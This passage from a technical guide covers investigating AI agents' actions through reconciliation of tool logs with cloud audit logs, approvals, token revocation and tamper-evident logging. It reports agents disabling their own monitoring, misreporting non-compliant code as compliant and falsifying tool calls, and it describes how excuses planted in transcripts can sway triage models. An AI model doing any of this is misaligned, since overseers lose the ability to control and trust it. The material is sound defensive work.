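The agent might still have caused D3 by editing the backup job's list of snapshots. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed for cases like this. The monitor labels each request to the model and passes the label to the processes that act on the reply. When one of those processes writes a file, the monitor attaches the label to the file, and any process that later opens the file receives the label too. If the agent had edited the list, the backup job would have received the label when it opened the list.

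Bao and colleagues tested this with an agent that wrote a malicious script and scheduled it to run every hour. The machine's scheduler later ran the script, which opened a connection to the attacker. The scheduler was not a descendant of the agent, and the delay was far longer than AgentSight's window, but the labels still connected the attack to the original request. Monitoring made three ordinary jobs take 4.5 to 8 per cent longer. Two case studies are the only evidence of accuracy, and the researchers have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to spread when they should. *Agent-Warden* (2026) follows similar paths through files but does not record network activity or messages to the model.

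### What could explain A3 and D4

For A3, the investigator should first check whether S4 still exists, and also compare its creation time with an earlier inventory in case someone has made a new snapshot with the same name.

| Explanation for A3 | Is S4 still there? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reported success without sending the request | Yes | The sensor shows no connection to the cloud, or shows that the program ended with an error |
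| The cloud accepted the request but did not complete it | Yes | The agent platform saved a request identifier, and the cloud provider can find the failed job |
| The agent or its tool invented the result | Yes | The transcript contains a result, but the sensor shows no process that could have produced it |
| The request went to another account or region | Yes, in the expected place | The other account or region has a log entry for the deletion |
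| Someone had already deleted S4, and the tool treated "not found" as success | No | The cloud log has an earlier deletion |
| The agent deleted S4, but the log entry is late, lost or removed | No | The saved response has a request identifier, and a later search or a backup copy of the log may contain the entry |

If the provider confirms that a saved request identifier matches a request to delete S4, the agent did not invent the call. If the platform normally saves identifiers and has none for A3, the request probably never reached the cloud. The investigator should save S4's current state promptly, because the backup job might delete the snapshot overnight.

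For D4, the sensor makes two explanations unlikely. The backup job did not start the process, and the request came from the agent's own machine, so a thief using a copied token elsewhere is an unlikely source. Four possibilities remain:

- The script has always left a background process running. Earlier runs should then have left one too.
- The agent added the background process during this run. The evidence of who wrote the script would show this.
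- Another program changed the script, or changed a file from which the script reads snapshot names. File entries from before the run would identify that program.
- A reused process number has made an unrelated process look like the script's child. The processes' start times would settle this.

The first possibility is an ordinary programming fault. The second is more worrying because the agent may have arranged for a deletion to happen after its logged call ended. Both would leave the same entry in the cloud log.

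### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate matcher produces mostly false alarms if real ones are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions, and the agent side truly failed to record 100 of them. The matcher correctly leaves those 100 unmatched, but it also fails to match 0.5 per cent of the others:

false alarms = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

share of alarms that are real = 100 / (100 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

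The matcher is right about 99.5 per cent of recorded actions, but it still raises 50 false alarms for every real one. An alarm counts as real if the agent side has no record of the action, though the action may have been harmless. If each alarm took 15 minutes to check, checking all 5,100 would take about 1,275 hours.

The share of alarms that are real rises quickly as the error rate falls. An error rate of 0.05 per cent would produce about 500 false alarms, and 17 per cent of all alarms would be real. At 0.01 per cent, half would be real.

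Those rates are easier to reach than they sound because many errors share a cause. A renamed field or a stopped relay can leave thousands of entries unmatched. If 4,000 of the 5,000 false alarms came from a tool that logs one entry for a whole batch of operations, fixing that tool's records would raise the share of alarms that are real to 9 per cent. It therefore makes sense to group alarms by tool, machine and software version before investigating them individually. Waiting for late log entries and running the comparison again would remove more false alarms.

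### Ranking what remains

Security teams have the same difficulty when they look for rare attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared ways of finding them in a simulated company based on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulation had 35 log sources, about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack. Rules that checked one event at a time found 73 per cent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, far more than a team could read.

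One of the more successful methods gave less weight to rules that fire often. If a rule gives an event the score s and fires f times a day, the event's weight is:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

An event with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 if its rule fires ten times a day, but only 0.008 if the rule fires 990 times. The system then adds the event to the current risk r of the person, account or machine concerned:

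new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two events with weights of 0.4 give a risk of 0.64, so several unusual events together can raise an alarm that none would raise alone. Compared with a milder discount for frequent rules, this weighting reduced false alarms from 290 to 30 a day and found the same 62 per cent of attacks. A reconciliation team could treat unmatched events in the same way, giving less weight to kinds that go unmatched every day, but an attacker could then hide among those common events.

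Connecting identities also helped. One comparison tested the system with each identity's risk kept separate and with some of it shared with linked accounts, devices and services. With ten false alarms a day allowed, sharing risk raised the proportion of attacks found from 62 to 81 per cent for attacks that crossed several layers of systems, but only from 63 to 66 per cent for attacks within one layer. When Canale removed the inventory that links devices to their owners, false alarms rose by 64 per cent.

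Teams also reduce alarms by adding exceptions for activity they know to be harmless. In the simulation, rules tuned this way detected 85 per cent of attacks whose type existed during tuning, but only 22 per cent of those whose type was created afterwards. An exception should therefore be narrow, such as one script on one machine, and should expire.

These results are probably better than a real company would get, because the simulation had every log and identity table. On real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the methods found the activity of a team posing as attackers only once under the same limit on false alarms.

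### Whether language models should do the matching

Where both records contain exact values, ordinary code seems a better choice than a language model for pairing events. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with a simple rule that counted shared words. The task was to decide whether two product listings described the same item. The model's F1 score was 0.948 and the rule's was 0.950. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found, up to a maximum of 1.

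The rule was right and the model wrong on 67 of the 2,194 pairs. In most of these, the listings had the same product code but different descriptions, and the model gave the code too little weight. In reconciliation, the same mistake would be to ignore a shared request identifier because the agent described its action in unusual words.

Shrestha then told the model to rely more on codes. In a small trial, the new instructions corrected 28 of the 67 errors and made only one of 50 other answers wrong, but on the full set they lowered F1 to 0.914. A company that changes its matcher's instructions should therefore test them on a large sample. The sample should also contain a realistic share of false pairs. Half the pairs in this test were true, but true pairs are much rarer in a busy log.

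The model did better when the task needed background knowledge. It detected wrong brand names with an F1 of 0.833, against 0.721 for a rule that looked for the manufacturer's name in the title. In reconciliation, a model could similarly suggest that two differently named fields mean the same thing, or explain what an unfamiliar script does. Code could then test the suggestion on known pairs.

Researchers have mostly evaluated models on investigating logs, which is a broader task than pairing entries. The questions in *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) require following evidence through 57 tables of security logs, and the best model in its published results scored 0.606. Anand and colleagues found that models from 2025 too often flagged harmless activity as malicious. On the public log set, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both detected all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of 145 harmless sections of log,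 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. The models reacted strongly to odd names and large numbers of events, which are common when agents work normally.

*OrgForge-IT* (2026) cites a more favourable result from a multi-agent system that correlated email, server and network activity and substantially reduced false alarms. But it also criticises existing benchmarks for relying on multiple-choice questions instead of making models find evidence in raw logs.

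Models can also dismiss alarms too readily. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a set of 1,247 security alerts and let it search the surrounding logs. They tried five common ways of organising the investigation, and with each one the model dismissed at least 40.4 per cent of the alerts that came from attacks. With one method, it dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search found something.

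This failure matters for A3 and D4. A search may find nothing because the entry is late, the account name is wrong or the sensor was off. Asking the model to check its own work did not help. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues did much better with a design that divides the work among three agents. One proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. Dismissing an alert requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete search. With the same model, this design missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts. The test covered a narrow range of attacks, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning.

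Newer models have not removed the trade-off. When Canale let Gemini 4 review every alarm in November 2026, false alarms fell by about 90 per cent, from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but the analysts' list also lost 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. If the same rates applied to the million agent actions, about 500 false alarms and 69 real ones would remain. The share of alarms that were real would rise from 2 to 12 per cent, but analysts would no longer see 31 of the 100 unrecorded actions.

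The model worked better with less authority. Canale combined it with stronger detection and a fixed policy that sent the highest-risk alarms straight to analysts. The model could close other alarms only if it was at least 90 per cent confident. In three simulations, 25 detected attacks depended on the model's decisions, and none were lost. In three new simulations, 4 out of 23 were lost.

An agent's transcript is also a problem because the agent wrote much of the text that a model would read. In Canale's tests, direct orders to ignore an alarm rarely worked, but plausible excuses, such as a note that a team had authorised a program for an urgent repair, sometimes did. An agent could put a similar excuse in its transcript, with or without meaning to deceive. Matching should therefore rely on identifiers, times and ancestry, which code can compare without reading the agent's explanation. *Fine-Tuning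 Small Language Models for Solution-Oriented Windows Event Log Analysis* (2026) similarly uses a separate program, DepCOMM, to correlate log entries before any language model analyses them.

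## Checking approvals and revocations against actions

Pairing A2 with D2 shows that the agent's script deleted snapshot S2, but not that anyone agreed to the deletion. To find out whether anyone did, an investigator has to compare the deletion with the approval behind the call. D4 needs a further check because it happened thirty seconds after an administrator revoked the agent's token.

### What an approval has to record

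All three calls in the example had approvals. If the records contained only "approved by engineer-17 at 10:00", each approval could apply to any of the calls. The table shows what a fuller record for A1 might contain, with times from the agent platform's clock.

| Field | Value for A1 | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | engineer-17 | Nobody can check whether the approver had the authority, or was even a person |
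| Command and arguments | Delete snapshot S1 | The approval could fit any deletion |
| Target | The company's main cloud account and region | The same command could run against another account |
| Run and call | The run's identifier, A1 | Another run could use the approval |
| Time of approval | 10:00:03.0 | Someone could have approved the call afterwards |
| Expiry | 10:05:03.0 | The agent could use the approval next week |
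| Number of uses | One | The agent could repeat the action |

The record can contain a hash of the command instead of the command itself. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it almost always changes when the data changes. The agent platform calculates the hash when the approver agrees and again just before the tool is due to run, and doesn't run the tool if the two hashes differ. Both calculations have to put the arguments in the same order and format, because a harmless rearrangement would also change the hash.

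A hash keeps long commands out of the log, but it hides little if there are few possible commands, because anyone could hash "delete S1", "delete S2" and so on until one matched. Somebody also has to keep the original command, because an investigator can't read it from the hash.

For A2, a hash of the command would cover only the name cleanup.sh. If someone edited the script after the approval, the hash would stay the same. The record therefore needs a hash of the script's contents too, and the platform has to run the copy it hashed.

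Goli would also record the policy version, the inputs to the decision, and the permissions and token scope in force at the time. Goli argues that a separate policy layer, rather than the model's own reasoning, should make and record the decision. If the agent could write to the approval log, it could add an approval that nobody gave.

### How an approval can fit the wrong action

Arguments can change between the approval and the action for legitimate reasons. In Claude Code, the permission check on a call can also rewrite the call's input, for example to restrict a command to one folder. The arguments logged with the approval may therefore differ from those logged with the result. An investigator who finds a difference should look for a rewriting rule before suspecting the agent of swapping the arguments.

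Reuse is a problem if the approval doesn't limit how many times it can be used. Deleting snapshot S1 a second time would do nothing because it no longer exists, but paying an invoice twice would cost money.

A retry can look like reuse of an approval. If the network loses the reply to A1, the tool may send the same request again, and the cloud receives two requests with one approval. The company could reasonably allow identical retries until one succeeds. Some services make retries safer by accepting an identifier with each request and carrying out only one request per identifier.

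But if the agent changes the command after a failure, it is no longer retrying the approved action. An agent whose deletion fails might add an option that overrides a safety check, or try another account. Goli warns against treating a blocked request as an instruction to find another route. The new command needs its own approval, even if the purpose is the same.

A blanket permission covers a type of action rather than a single action. OpenAI (2026) gives an example from its own use of Codex, in which a rule allows any command that begins with "kubectl get", "kubectl describe" or "kubectl logs". These commands read information from Kubernetes, software that manages containers. The rule checks only how a command begins, so the person who wrote the rule never sees the rest. The risk is modest for commands that read information, but a similar rule for snapshot deletions would cover S1 to S5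 and every other snapshot in the account. The investigator would find no individual approval and would have to establish who wrote the rule and whether it was in force at the time.

An ordinary instruction to the agent is even weaker evidence of approval. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. An agent's interpretation of its instructions should therefore not count as approval.

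A script can have effects that the approver never saw, as cleanup.sh did. The platform could show the approver the script's contents, or first run the script in a mode that lists the snapshots without deleting them. Neither would be reliable if the script chose its snapshots each time it ran, because the list could change between the approval and the deletion. A stronger method is to have a gateway in front of the cloud service block the deletion of anything not on the approved list. With only S2 on the list, the gateway would have blocked the deletion of S5, whichever process requested it.

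### What Claude Code and Codex log about approvals

Claude Code exports an event each time it decides whether a tool may run. The event includes the tool's name, whether Claude Code accepted or rejected the call, and the call's identifier. The event for the result includes the same identifier, so an investigator can join the two. Both events omit the command unless someone has turned on the extra setting.

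The event also includes the source of the decision. The source is user_temporary both when the user answers "Yes" once and when the user allows file edits or reads for the rest of the session. If the user chooses not to be asked again, the source is user_permanent and Claude Code saves a rule. Later calls allowed by that rule normally have the source config.

For an investigator, config is the least useful value. According to Anthropic, it can mean a company policy, a personal rule, an earlier permission for the session, the current permission mode or a tool that is inherently safe, and the event does not show which one applied. If an engineer had told Claude Code weeks ago not to ask again about running cleanup.sh, the event for A2 would show that the configuration allowed the call but would not link it to the engineer's decision.

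Claude Code also logs `config` when a permission request fails for technical reasons. Versions before 2.1.216 logged these failures as user rejections, so their logs may contain rejections that no user made.

The values have a different meaning when another program runs Claude Code without an interactive user. In such a session, calls that match an earlier choice keep the source user_permanent or user_temporary, so ten events that look like ten human approvals may all come from one approval.

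Other Claude Code records can fill some of these gaps. Claude Code logs changes of permission mode, so an investigator can find out whether someone had switched a session to bypassPermissions mode. If an administrator has turned on tracing, it also records how long each call waited for a decision. This can help show whether an engineer read a command before approving it, since someone who approved 200 lines after half a second is unlikely to have read them.

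Identifying the approver can still be difficult. In Claude Tag, people ask Claude to do work in a shared channel, and Claude acts under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation. Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields in events to identify who made the request.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex exports no events until someone turns the export on. It can then log each decision about a tool and the approval policy in force when a conversation starts.

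| What an investigator needs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier that links the decision to the call | Yes | Yes |
| Command | In the decision event, with an extra setting | In the result event |
| Whether approval was for one action or the session | Not always clear | Yes |
| Who or what decided | Configuration, hook or user | Configuration, user or automatic reviewer |
| Which rule allowed the action | No | No |
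| Expiry and number of uses | No | No |

Many Codex actions need no approval. On a developer's machine, Codex normally runs in a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and blocks network access. In the usual configuration, it can read files, make edits and run commands in its working folder without asking, but it asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Most of this routine work would look unauthorised to an analyst who expected an approval for every action, so the analyst first has to check whether the policy required approval.

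Users can also send approval requests to an automatic reviewer, another AI agent. It looks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting changes that weaken security, and destructive actions. The reviewer denies requests it rates as critical risks and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run.

Since March 2026, Codex has logged the reviewer's approvals separately from a person's. The Codex app can also show a risk level and an assessment of the user's authorisation for each reviewed request. A company should keep both, because the reviewer's approval may depend on how it interpreted the user's instructions.

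OpenAI uses these logs with its endpoint alerts. When an alert shows that Codex did something unusual, an AI triage agent examines the original request, the tool activity, the approval decisions and the results. It then passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or something more serious.

### From a revocation to its enforcement

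A revocation goes through several steps before it takes effect. Someone decides to withdraw access, and the authorization server records the revocation. Every service that accepts the token then has to receive this information and start refusing requests.

Suppose the cloud service in the example is behind a gateway, a group of servers that check the token sent with each request. To save time, each server stores the result of a check for 60 seconds. The server that handled D4 had last checked the agent's token at 10:00:37.0, when the background process asked for a list of snapshots. The token was valid then, so the server would accept it until 10:01:37.0 without checking again. D4 came at 10:01:30.0, seven seconds before the stored result expired.

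| Step | Time on the cloud's clock | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | Unknown | The administrator's messages or support ticket |
| Issued | 10:01:00.0 | The authorization server's log |
| Received by the server that handled D4 | At its first token check after 10:01:37.0 | The gateway's log of token checks |
| Enforced by that server | Immediately after that check | The first refused request |

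Another server in the gateway could have enforced the revocation earlier. The server that handled D1 had checked the token at about 10:00:07, so it would have checked it again for any request from about 10:01:07 onward and would have refused D4. Investigators therefore need to know which server handled each request.

If nobody used the token again after D4, the gateway's logs contain no refusal. The investigator can work out when each server would have started refusing it, but has no direct evidence that any of them did.

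### Tokens that work until they expire

Some services never check with the authorization server. They accept self-contained tokens, which include their own permissions and expiry time under the authorization server's digital signature. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that a service using Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, verifies the signature with a public key, reads the permissions and expiry time from the token, and does not contact Entra ID again.

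Revocation does not alter tokens already issued, so a self-contained token may work until it expires. Entra ID tokens normally expire 60 to 90 minutes after issue, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). If the agent in the example had received a one-hour self-contained token at 10:00:00, it could have kept deleting snapshots for 59 minutes after the revocation.

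*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) only partly solves this problem. It defines a request that a program can send to the authorization server when it no longer needs a token. The server has to invalidate the token immediately, though the standard allows for a delay before the change reaches some servers. For self-contained tokens, the suggested options are short lifetimes or a separate arrangement between the authorization server and the services, which the standard does not define.

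A success response to a revocation request does not prove that the revocation worked. The authorization server returns the same success code if the token in the request was already invalid. If the agent platform submitted the wrong token, it could get a success response while the token it meant to revoke continued to work. The revocation log should include an identifier for the submitted token so that an investigator can check whether it was the right one.

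Revoking one token may also leave a related one valid. A program often has an access token, which it uses for requests, and a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that revoking the refresh token may not invalidate the current access token. If the administrator revokes only the access token, the refresh token may stay valid, and the agent could use it to get a new access token.

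### Asking the authorization server or waiting for a message

The gateway in the example uses introspection, which lets a service check with the authorization server whether a token is active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the standard also known as RFC 7662, requires the reply to contain a true or false answer and allows it to include details such as the token's permissions and expiry time. If a service checks the token on every request, a revocation takes effect almost immediately, but the load on the authorization server is much higher.

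Services may store the answers to reduce this load. Richer warns that this creates a period in which a revoked token still works, and suggests that highly sensitive systems could avoid storing answers. If an answer includes the token's expiry time, the service must not use the stored answer after that time.

If the token is inactive, the authorization server should not return the reason. The gateway's log may therefore show a refusal without showing whether the token had expired or someone had revoked it. An investigator also needs the authorization server's log to find out which happened.

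The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages that an identity provider can send to other services when a user's or program's access changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) includes a message for reporting a revoked session. The OpenID Foundation has approved CAEP as a final specification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*.

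A CAEP message can contain both the time a revocation happened and the time the sender issued the message. In the specification's illustrative example, these are 168 seconds apart, so an investigator who mistook the issue time for the revocation time would date that revocation almost three minutes late. The revocation time is optional, so some messages may contain only the issue time. Another optional field shows whether an administrator, a user, a policy or a system caused the change.

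The message cannot show when the service received it or acted on it, so the service has to log both times. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft set of common requirements, lets services either receive messages as they occur or collect them periodically. It sets no deadline for acting on them.

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* sets near real-time enforcement as the goal but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes while events reach the services. Because revocation is faster, Microsoft lets some tokens last up to 28 hours. That is reasonable if the events arrive, but if one got lost, a revoked token might work for more than a day instead of about an hour.

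The table compares these methods for the revocation at 10:01:00. It assumes that the authorization server itself causes no delay.

| How the cloud service checks the token | Latest time the agent's token could work |
|---|---|
| Introspection for every request | 10:01:00 |
| Introspection, with answers stored for 60 seconds | 10:02:00 |
| CAEP message that takes 15 minutes to have an effect | 10:16:00 |
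| Self-contained one-hour token issued at 10:00:00 | 11:00:00 |

A company may use several of these methods at once for the same agent, so a revocation is complete only when the slowest service has enforced it.

### Why an action can follow a revocation

When an action follows a revocation, the service may have enforced the revocation late, it may have accepted the request beforehand and finished the work afterwards, or the request may have used another credential. The account name and the time of the action are not enough to tell these cases apart.

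| Explanation | Evidence | What the company should change |
|---|---|---|
| Late enforcement | A request with the revoked token arrived after the revocation | How often the service checks tokens |
| Work already in progress | The request arrived before the revocation, but the service finished later | The procedure for cancelling accepted requests |
| Another credential | The request had a different token identifier | Which credentials it revokes |

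The evidence for D4 points to late enforcement. The sensor shows that process 4301, which sent the request, started at 10:01:27.2 on the agent's machine. Corrected for the clock offset, that is between 10:01:29.3 and 10:01:29.9 on the cloud's clock. The cloud could not have accepted the request before the revocation at 10:01:00.0, because the process did not exist yet. If the gateway's log also contains the identifier of the agent's token for this request, that would rule out another credential.

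Although the background process was already running at the time of the revocation, each new request still had to pass the gateway, so D4 does not count as work in progress at the cloud service.

The result would be different if the cloud had accepted the deletion of S5 at 10:00:50 and taken 40 seconds to complete it. A log that records only completion times would still show 10:01:30.0. Revoking a token may not cancel requests that a service has already accepted, so Goli recommends a tested procedure that also halts the agent and cancels its queued actions.

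Other credentials are easy to overlook when programs share an account. The agent might have found a backup job's token, or a tool server might have exchanged the agent's token for a delegation token that was still valid after the revocation. An investigator should search the authorization server's log for tokens it issued to the agent or its tools before and after the revocation.

Revoking everything at once would deal with most of these cases. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request telling an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require the user to sign in again. In the example, this could also stop the backups. The proposal was an Internet-Draft due to expire on 29 August 2026. Companies can also replace credentials manually, as Hugging Face did after the July 2026 intrusion.

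### Sorting the actions

The following test sorts each action that an investigator has traced to the agent. To allow for clock error, it uses a time range for each event. The request arrived between l and h, and the authorization server issued the revocation between r₁ and r₂, all on the same clock.

1. Compare the action with the revocation. If l > r₂, the agent performed it after the revocation. If h < r₁, the action came first. If the ranges overlap, the order is undetermined.
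2. Look for an approval linked to the tool call behind the action. If the policy allowed the call without asking anyone, use the rule that allowed it. If there is neither, the action is unapproved.
3. Check that the approval was valid. The whole range from l to h has to fall after the approval and before its expiry, and the approval must have had a use left. If it had clearly expired or had no uses left, the action is unapproved.
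4. Compare the run, command, arguments and target. If they all match, the action is approved. If any of them differs, the approval was for something else.

If a field is missing and no other evidence can replace it, the result is undetermined. The investigator should classify any action taken after the revocation as post-revocation, whether or not it was approved, but should also record the approval result because it may show a separate problem.

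Clock error matters most for actions close to the revocation. Suppose the agent platform had recorded another request reaching the cloud at 10:00:57.6 on the platform's clock. With an offset of 2.1 to 2.7 seconds, the cloud's clock would have read between 10:00:59.7 and 10:01:00.3. That range includes the time of the revocation, so it would be impossible to tell which came first. D4 came 30 seconds after the revocation, so this uncertainty does not affect their order.

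| Action | What the approval covered | Time relative to the revocation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Deletion of S1 | 52.3 seconds before | Approved |
| D2 | Running cleanup.sh | 36 seconds before | Approved for something else |
| D4 | Running cleanup.sh | 30 seconds after | Performed after revocation |

Deletion D3 is not in the table because the backup job made it. The investigator should check that deletion against the job's schedule and permissions.

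The engineer agreed to run the script that deleted S2, but the record contains only the script's name, so there is no evidence that the engineer agreed to delete S2. The result for D2 would change to "approved" if the approval included a hash of the script's contents and those contents listed S2. It would also change if the engineer had approved a general limit that covered S2, such as all snapshots more than 90 days old.

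D4 has both problems, because the approval for cleanup.sh did not cover S5 either. If the company only shortened how long its gateway stores token checks, the same script could still delete an unapproved snapshot before the next revocation.

A3 has an approval to delete S4 but no observed deletion, so there is no action to sort. The approval may still be usable. If the platform counts a use only after the cloud confirms the deletion, another process could use the approval before it expires at, say, 10:05:38. The company should cancel it until somebody has explained what happened to S4.

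The test uses the time the revocation was issued because the agent's authority ended then. An action after that time does not show that the agent knowingly ignored the revocation, because the administrator revoked the token at the authorization server and perhaps nobody told the agent platform. To judge whether the gateway worked properly, the investigator should compare D4 with the time its server received the revocation. The server accepted D4 before it received the revocation, so it worked as configured. The delay came from the company's decision to store token checks for 60 seconds.

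## Missing, altered and expired records

The link between the agent and the deletion of S5 depends on one entry, in which the endpoint sensor recorded at 10:00:33.5 that cleanup.sh had started process 4245. Without that entry, nobody could have identified the parent of the process that sent the request, and D4 might have looked like another program's work. An investigator therefore needs to know whether a record is complete before drawing conclusions from the absence of an entry.

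### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

The simplest way to detect a missing entry is to number entries as the software writes them. If a sensor's log contains entries 501, 502 and 504, entry 503 is missing. The neighbouring timestamps also show roughly when the missing event happened. If entry 502 is from 10:00:31 and entry 504 is from 10:01:27, the sensor wrote entry 503 within those 56 seconds.

Numbering does not reveal missing entries at the end of a log. If the collector lost entries 503 and 504 and nothing followed them, the log would stop at 502, just as it would if the machine had nothing more to record. The sensor can solve this by sending a heartbeat, which is a message sent at fixed intervals even when there is nothing to report. If each heartbeat includes the number of the latest entry, a collector that receives "504" but holds nothing after 502 can tell that two entries are missing.

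If the heartbeats stop, the sensor may have crashed, the machine may be off or the network may have failed. Whatever the cause, a log that shows no deletions during that period is not evidence that none happened. The agents in the July 2026 incident also used heartbeats. Wijk and colleagues describe one that set up a program to post regular messages on the agents' shared message board so the others could see when its container reset.

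Sequence numbers and heartbeats are better at detecting accidental loss than tampering. Someone with administrator rights on the machine could delete entries and renumber the rest, or keep the heartbeat going while the sensor records nothing.

### A three-entry hash chain

A hash chain makes later changes to a log easier to detect. The software calculates each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it.

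Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose results are too long to work out by hand. For this example, suppose that each entry has a numerical code and that its hash is the remainder after dividing by 997:

hash = (31 × previous hash + code) mod 997

The calculation starts from 0. For the agent's three tool calls, it gives:

| Entry | Code | Before taking the remainder | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
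| A1: delete S1 | 101 | 31 × 0 + 101 = 101 | 101 |
| A2: run cleanup.sh | 200 | 31 × 101 + 200 = 3,331 | 340 |
| A3: delete S4, successful | 104 | 31 × 340 + 104 = 10,644 | 674 |

Suppose someone later changes A2 to "run check.sh", which has the code 205. Recalculating the hash for A2 now gives 345, but the file still has 340. If they also change that hash to 345, the mismatch moves to A3, whose hash should now be 829 instead of 674.

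An editor who can rewrite the whole file can also correct A3's hash, leaving the hashes 101, 345 and 829, which are consistent with each other. The only way to detect the change is to compare the file with something the editor could not reach, such as a note kept elsewhere that the log had three entries and ended in 674.

| What happened | Check of the file alone | Check against the outside note |
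|---|---|---|
| Someone edited A2 and left the hashes alone | Fails | Fails |
| Someone edited A2 and recalculated the hashes | Passes | Fails, because the log ends in 829 |
| Someone removed A2 and recalculated the hashes | Passes | Fails, because the log has two entries and ends in 244 |
| A3 was false from the start, and S4 still exists | Passes | Passes |
| Nobody wrote an entry for the deletion of S5 | Passes | Passes |

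An organisation needs a second record for the cases in the last two rows. A chain protects whatever the software wrote, including a false report of success, and it contains no entry for an action that the software never logged. The investigator still has to compare A3 and D4 with the cloud audit log.

The toy function is also much too weak for real use. A forger could replace A2 with any entry whose code was 1,197, because adding 997 leaves the remainder unchanged. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

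### What halo-record adds

Halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, is a recent example of a hash-chained log for agents. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes it as running inside the agent and writing one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Each line includes the hash of the line before. Anyone with the file, including an agent vendor's customer, can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission.

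The package stores hashes of a call's arguments and a summary instead of the original arguments. To remove passwords and personal data from the summary, it searches for common patterns, so it may miss secrets in unusual formats. These measures protect privacy, but an investigator who wanted to know which snapshots a script listed would need the original arguments from another source.

Zorz writes that the operator of a log can delete the records of an awkward day and recalculate the chain, which is the gap in the last row of the table. To prevent this, halo-record relies on a witness, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. A witness run by the vendor itself gives the customer no proof. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, and says that most of the project's users so far are engineers and security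 researchers trying it out.

How much a witness protects depends on how often it stores those two numbers. If it stored them every hour, on the hour, an intruder who took control at 10:50 could rewrite everything since 10:00 before the witness stored them again. The snapshot run lasted less than two minutes, so an hourly witness could miss a complete rewrite of it. A witness also can't detect that an event was never recorded, because it counts only the records that exist.

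Amazon's CloudTrail offers a similar check on the defender side. If a customer turns this check on, CloudTrail produces a signed file every hour that lists the hashes of the log files it has delivered and refers to the previous signed file. The customer can then detect a deleted or edited log file, even if whoever did it had full access to the storage.

### Signatures and protected storage

A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. The writer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the contents have not changed since. But the signature proves only that the signer had access to the private key, so an agent that can use the key can also sign false entries.

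A post on the forum LessWrong, *the agents used better integrity primitives than their...*, points out that some of the agents in the July 2026 incident began signing their messages to each other. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys, and 429 of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board were signed. But any agent could publish a key under any name, and at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

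The LessWrong post proposes that the software that carries out tool calls should sign each entry with a key the agent cannot reach. It also recommends forward security, where the software regularly replaces its key and destroys the old one. A thief who stole the key at noon could forge entries from then on but could not re-sign that morning's entries. This is sensible, though a signer outside the agent's reach may still receive false information from a machine the agent controls.

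Signatures and chains reveal damage to logs but do not repair it. Keeping the logs in storage that the agent cannot write to can prevent the damage. Cloud providers offer storage in which files cannot be changed or deleted for a set period, even by an administrator. The logging software needs only permission to add entries. In the snapshot example, svc-ops should have no permission to delete the logs.

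An agent that cannot alter the record of its actions can still misreport them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether AI models would cheat on programming tasks, and kept its record of every action outside the container, where the agents could not change it. Only 30 per cent of the agents' reports clearly explained the conflict between the code and the specification, while over a fifth presented non-compliant code as compliant. Kimi K3 explained the conflict in 84 per cent of its cheating episodes and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none.

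### Falsified transcripts in the July 2026 incident

The transcripts from the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion show that falsification is a practical problem for investigators. Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 of them. At least 96, or roughly 7 per cent, contained false tool calls. Every case they found was small in scale and looked like a test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident is more reassuring.

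| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Transcripts of agents that used the message board, nearly all from 7 to 13 July | Training and evaluation runs of the models involved |
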